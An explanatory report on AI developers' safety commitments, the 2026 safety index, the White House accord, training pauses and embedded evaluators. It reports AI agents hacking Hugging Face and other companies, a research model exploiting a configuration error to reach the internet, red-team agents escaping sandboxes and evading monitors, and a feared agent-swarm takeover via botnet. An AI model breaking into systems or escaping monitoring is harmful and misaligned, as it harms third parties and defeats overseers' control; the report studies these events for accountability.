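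Anthropic could still have promised more. Williams and Freund suggest that it commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its safety goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither promise depends on what rivals do. A staffing minimum would also have given outsiders a figure for safety staff, which they now have to guess.

The collective-action argument is a good reason to limit a promise to pause, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023. Even then, the company expected that the hardest safeguards would need help from governments. When that help did not come, it weakened its promise instead of slowing down. By its own account, Anthropic had never reached the point where the policy required it to stop, so it did not strictly break the pledge, but people who had relied on the pledge lost the protection they thought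 they had.

The replacement goals are easier to meet. By April 2026 Anthropic had achieved two of them, launching some ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met a harder one in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers, meant to match everything hundreds of outside participants could find. This is useful work, but Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result.

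Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the new threshold and leaves out important information. In April 2026 the company also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, request a review and approve the reviewer.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their practices, whether or not they promised anything. Seven outside reviewers assign the grades using 37 indicators in six areas, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They rely mostly on public material and on a survey that five of the nine companies completed. The table shows the overall grades from July 2026 and the grades for the two areas most closely related to extinction.

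| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry, and no company got above a D+ in it. The reviewers did give credit for interpretability research, chain-of-thought monitoring and plans to deal with loss of control. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but got an F for its framework, which is a poor result for the commitments too.

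Not answering the survey probably lowered some companies' grades, since reviewers can't credit safety work they don't know about. But that doesn't explain every F, because Meta and Z.ai completed the survey and still failed on existential safety. That grade is based on only four indicators, and six companies share the lowest mark, so it can't be used to distinguish a company with modest plans from one with none.

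The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. On the American scale used here, a C+ starts at 2.3 points, so OpenAI's 2.28 earned it a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition. xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points. The points are a better measure of whether a company is improving.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* makes the broader objection that the index assesses how companies govern themselves and does not certify that any model is safe. A company could publish excellent policies and still train a dangerous system. Outside reviewers limit the influence of the institute, which has campaigned for a pause, but it still chose a set of standards that a critic of the extinction argument might reject. The index is decent evidence that companies have published little to show how they would control superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about what they do in private.

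### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page agreement on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

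Each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

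The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, when the companies promised outside testing of models but nobody had to check the safeguards. But the accord has no danger threshold and no duty to stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also leaves open the choice of auditor and test method. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one. Each auditor would report to its client's board, which may not want to publish bad news.

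No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats it as self-policing. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to admit embedded evaluators, which would give outsiders closer access.

The signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January. These dates make parts of the accord easy to check, but an outsider would need to see the auditor's findings to know whether the controls work.

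### Promises that have become law

Some of these promises are now legal duties. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, though the New York law does not take effect until January 2027. California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to Williams and Freund. Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework but must follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the fine matters less than the investigation and publicity it would bring. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

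### What makes a promise hold?

| Commitment | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 30 questions, answered from public documents up to the end of 2024 | Average 53%; range 13% to 83% |
| Seoul commitments, 2024: publish a framework | Whether the framework exists | At least 4 of the 16 original signatories missing by early 2026 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024: stop if the risk is intolerable | No common test; each company sets its own limit | Unknown |
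| Anthropic: stricter safeguards at the weapons threshold | Whether they were in place in time | Kept in May 2025, after a change to the security standard |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Whether it stopped when the policy required | Never tested; withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: roadmap goals | The company's own assessment | At least three achieved by October 2026 |
| White House accord, 2026 | Dated steps and an outside auditor | First deadline 31 December 2026 |

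Companies have most reliably kept promises that they could fulfil alone and that required only sacrifices they were willing to make. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards took real work, but they did not require the company to give up its competitive position. Keeping its promise to pause would have, and the pressure to abandon that promise grew as the gap between competitors narrowed.

Precise wording makes it harder for a company to claim it kept a promise it broke, so "Hire an auditor by 31 December" is a better promise than "empower trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues also recommend fitting commitments to each company's business and requiring it to publish what it has done, perhaps six months after signing. Precise wording could not protect the pledge to pause, because Anthropic could rewrite it.

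Anthropic's current policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. A year's notice before weakening any safeguard would give regulators, customers and staff time to object. It would also stop a company from deleting a threshold just as its models approach that threshold. A law that sets minimum safeguards can serve the same purpose, and it would also bind the careless competitors whose behaviour Anthropic cites as its reason for no longer promising to stop.

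## Did the warnings of 2026 make the companies slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time. Most of the pauses followed security incidents or worrying test results, and both companies kept launching models. The clearest exception came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks and said no incident had caused it. Two earlier calls to stop had not led to anything similar.

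### The calls of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among those who signed it. The Institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk had incorporated xAI the same month the letter was published. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter, so OpenAI was probably just following its own schedule.

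The institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it. Within about five weeks of the statement, Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Neither model was superintelligent, so the releases did not strictly go against the statement, but no leading company gave up the goal of building superintelligence.

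### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

Unlike both earlier calls, *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, came mainly from people who worked at the AI companies. It asked for help in developing ways to slow AI but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a company could agree with all of it without changing anything.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the same month also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents that other companies then disclosed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. It became known on 5 August that Meta's Muse model had hacked another company. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google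 disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news by 9 September. He accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic was racing to superintelligence because it considered itself the only responsible company. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic.

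Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training can free chips for paying customers, so a pause might have helped OpenAI commercially, though there is no evidence that the shortage prompted the idea.

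### Amodei's essay and the replies

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. It would do so with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei proposed three steps:

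1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

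Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Amodei calls embedded evaluators. These evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, but they could check whether companies keep a promise to slow down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that China could not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

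Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main concern, which is AI helping to build its successors inside the companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running on an unreleased model.

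Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. None of the four promised to limit how fast his company's models improve.

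Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. These responses made the second and third steps, which would limit the pace of AI, unlikely. Trump did agree with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But on 29 September, the day Trump signed the White House accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

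### What did OpenAI and Anthropic stop?

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. The table shows the main pauses and withheld releases of 2026.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Length | Stated reason | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible hacking ability | By 18 August |
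| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At least ten days from 18 August | The same, and a need for more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by Claude during tests | Evaluations resumed around the end of August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | 1 October |
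| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite when announced | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | None given when announced |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment; no incident | Planned for January 2027 |
| Anthropic, by 30 November | General release of new advanced models | Open-ended | To let safety and security keep pace | None given when announced |

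OpenAI's August measures did not stop all training. Fortune reports that smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in its August post that tougher security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

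The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults it found, barred internet access and resumed training.

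The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much other software uses. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code, so the pause benefited people outside OpenAI as well as the company itself. But it didn't show that the new defences would work. OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder route may still exist.

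In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found another exploit, which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The newspaper reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier.

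Anthropic is using its delay to improve security as well as alignment. Mathur reports that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using significant new algorithms in training, it also assesses whether they make models harder to monitor. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had caused "costly delays", but does not say what would end the hold on general release.

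### Which models did they launch in the same weeks?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to AFP. Astra's hacking ability had helped prompt the August measures. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported. That was ten days after Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and two days after OpenAI's second pause began.

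These launches show that the companies kept competing, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of research. A model released in September was already in development before Amodei's essay, and releasing a finished model doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. A launch can still speed up the race by earning money for more training and putting pressure on rivals. Anthropic's later hold on general releases addresses this effect more directly than Amodei's September essay did.

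### What caused each pause?

Existential-risk warnings were not the immediate cause of OpenAI's August pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to the attack and to OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The pause also came before Coxon resigned. But warnings probably had an indirect effect, because OpenAI had defined the critical level in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for catastrophic risks. The company might have worried less about the same test results if nobody had persuaded it to set a threshold.

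Reinforcement learning was also the obvious thing to stop after such an attack, because that is the stage of training in which agents practise using tools and software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, have teams attack them and expand its monitoring. A developer that did not fear extinction would also have had good reason to take these steps after its agents hacked another company.

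The September pause also followed an incident, though a smaller one than July's. Stopping the most advanced training because a model gained limited internet access is more cautious than stopping only after an attack. Public warnings may have contributed to that caution, but so may the embarrassment of a second escape within three months. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, so in that case the developer appears to have acted on its own tests.

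By then the companies were also under political and legal pressure. In thezvi's account of September, nearly eight in ten Americans in one poll wanted to slow or stop AI development. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, a legal advocacy group sued the company, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. In another poll, though, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. Much of this pressure concerned hacking rather than extinction. It grew sharply after Coxon resigned, so it explains what the companies did in the autumn better than it explains the August pause.

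Anthropic's November delay is the action most likely to have resulted from the warnings. The company said there had been no security incident or credible concern about one. The delay provides some of the extra time for alignment research that Amodei had called for. It also makes his warnings harder to dismiss as empty talk, and it came as the company faced criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

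Commercial motives are another possible explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei called for a slower pace. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would help preserve its lead. This objection applies less to the November delay, because a leader that stops alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up.

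Anthropic announced the six-week delay 11 days after raising $81 billion in its stock market debut, so it had plenty of cash to pay for it. According to Nolan's headline, the shares jumped on the news. Shares can move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. If delays don't frighten investors, they hurt the company less than people usually assume, and this one is weaker evidence of sacrifice.

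### Are the companies slowing down or just speeding up less?

Geoffrey Irving, one of Palisade's interviewees, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing the frontier is "don't speed up a lot". The Jerusalem Post quotes his alternative as "just slow down". He said this two months before Anthropic announced its delay, but his criticism still seems to apply, based on a rough calculation.

METR estimated, very roughly, that AI development at Anthropic had doubled in speed. At that pace, the company would make 104 weeks' worth of progress at the old speed in a year. If it stopped all development for six weeks of that year, it would still make (52 − 6) × 2 = 92 weeks' worth, which is 12% less than without the stop but 77% more than at the old speed. The real reduction is probably smaller, because Anthropic delayed pretraining but did not stop all research.

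Amodei wrote in September that progress "will still seem fast", but he argues that a modest delay can matter if companies use it well. In his second essay he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also said he would extend the delay if necessary. Even a complete six-week halt would use up less than a quarter of the American lead over China, which he puts at 6 to 12 months.

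Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. This is the year's only measure aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. The law Amodei proposes might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), so Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Two weeks may be long enough to find an obvious fault, but probably not one that appears only in unusual conditions.

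Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, which would have lifted the ban once scientists and the public were satisfied.

OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November. It wants shared standards that require developers to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass each new level of ability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

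OpenAI suggests setting the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. It promised to publish its progress on this measure, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the release of its data on past models. If every company published comparable figures, outsiders could see whether progress had slowed instead of inferring it from announcements. Somebody independent would have to choose the test text, since a model can score well on text it has already seen.

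### Did the outside evaluators get in?

Anthropic began to honour its pledge in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's redactions removed the most important data from METR's November report.

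These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

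OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi describes these arrangements:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
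- Goodfire does interpretability research, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi thinks the work is valuable but falls well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. The assessors can't use the company's internal chat system and can talk only to some staff. None of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of an embedded evaluator in Amodei's plan. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the published restrictions support much of their criticism. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still grant wider access.

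Before it joined the programme, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions. The warning also applies to Anthropic. By the end of November, evaluators at both companies could see more than before, but it was less clear whether either company would stop a training run on an evaluator's advice.

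### What did the other companies do?

Anthropic and OpenAI made the pledges of employee-like access. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which requires an outside auditor but lets a company give that auditor much less access. Meta delayed a model, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to 9to5Google. None of the three appears to have announced a pause in training like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Google and Meta had reported break-ins by their own models.

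Their reasons may differ. Zuckerberg questioned the need for a general slowdown, and Musk doubted that research would slow. Hassabis has supported slowing down if others do too, so the lack of an agreement may be a bigger reason for Google DeepMind than a lack of concern. Companies can also pause work without telling anyone, just as OpenAI restarted work three weeks before announcing it. Embedded evaluators at Google, Meta and xAI could tell outsiders whether those companies had slowed down privately.
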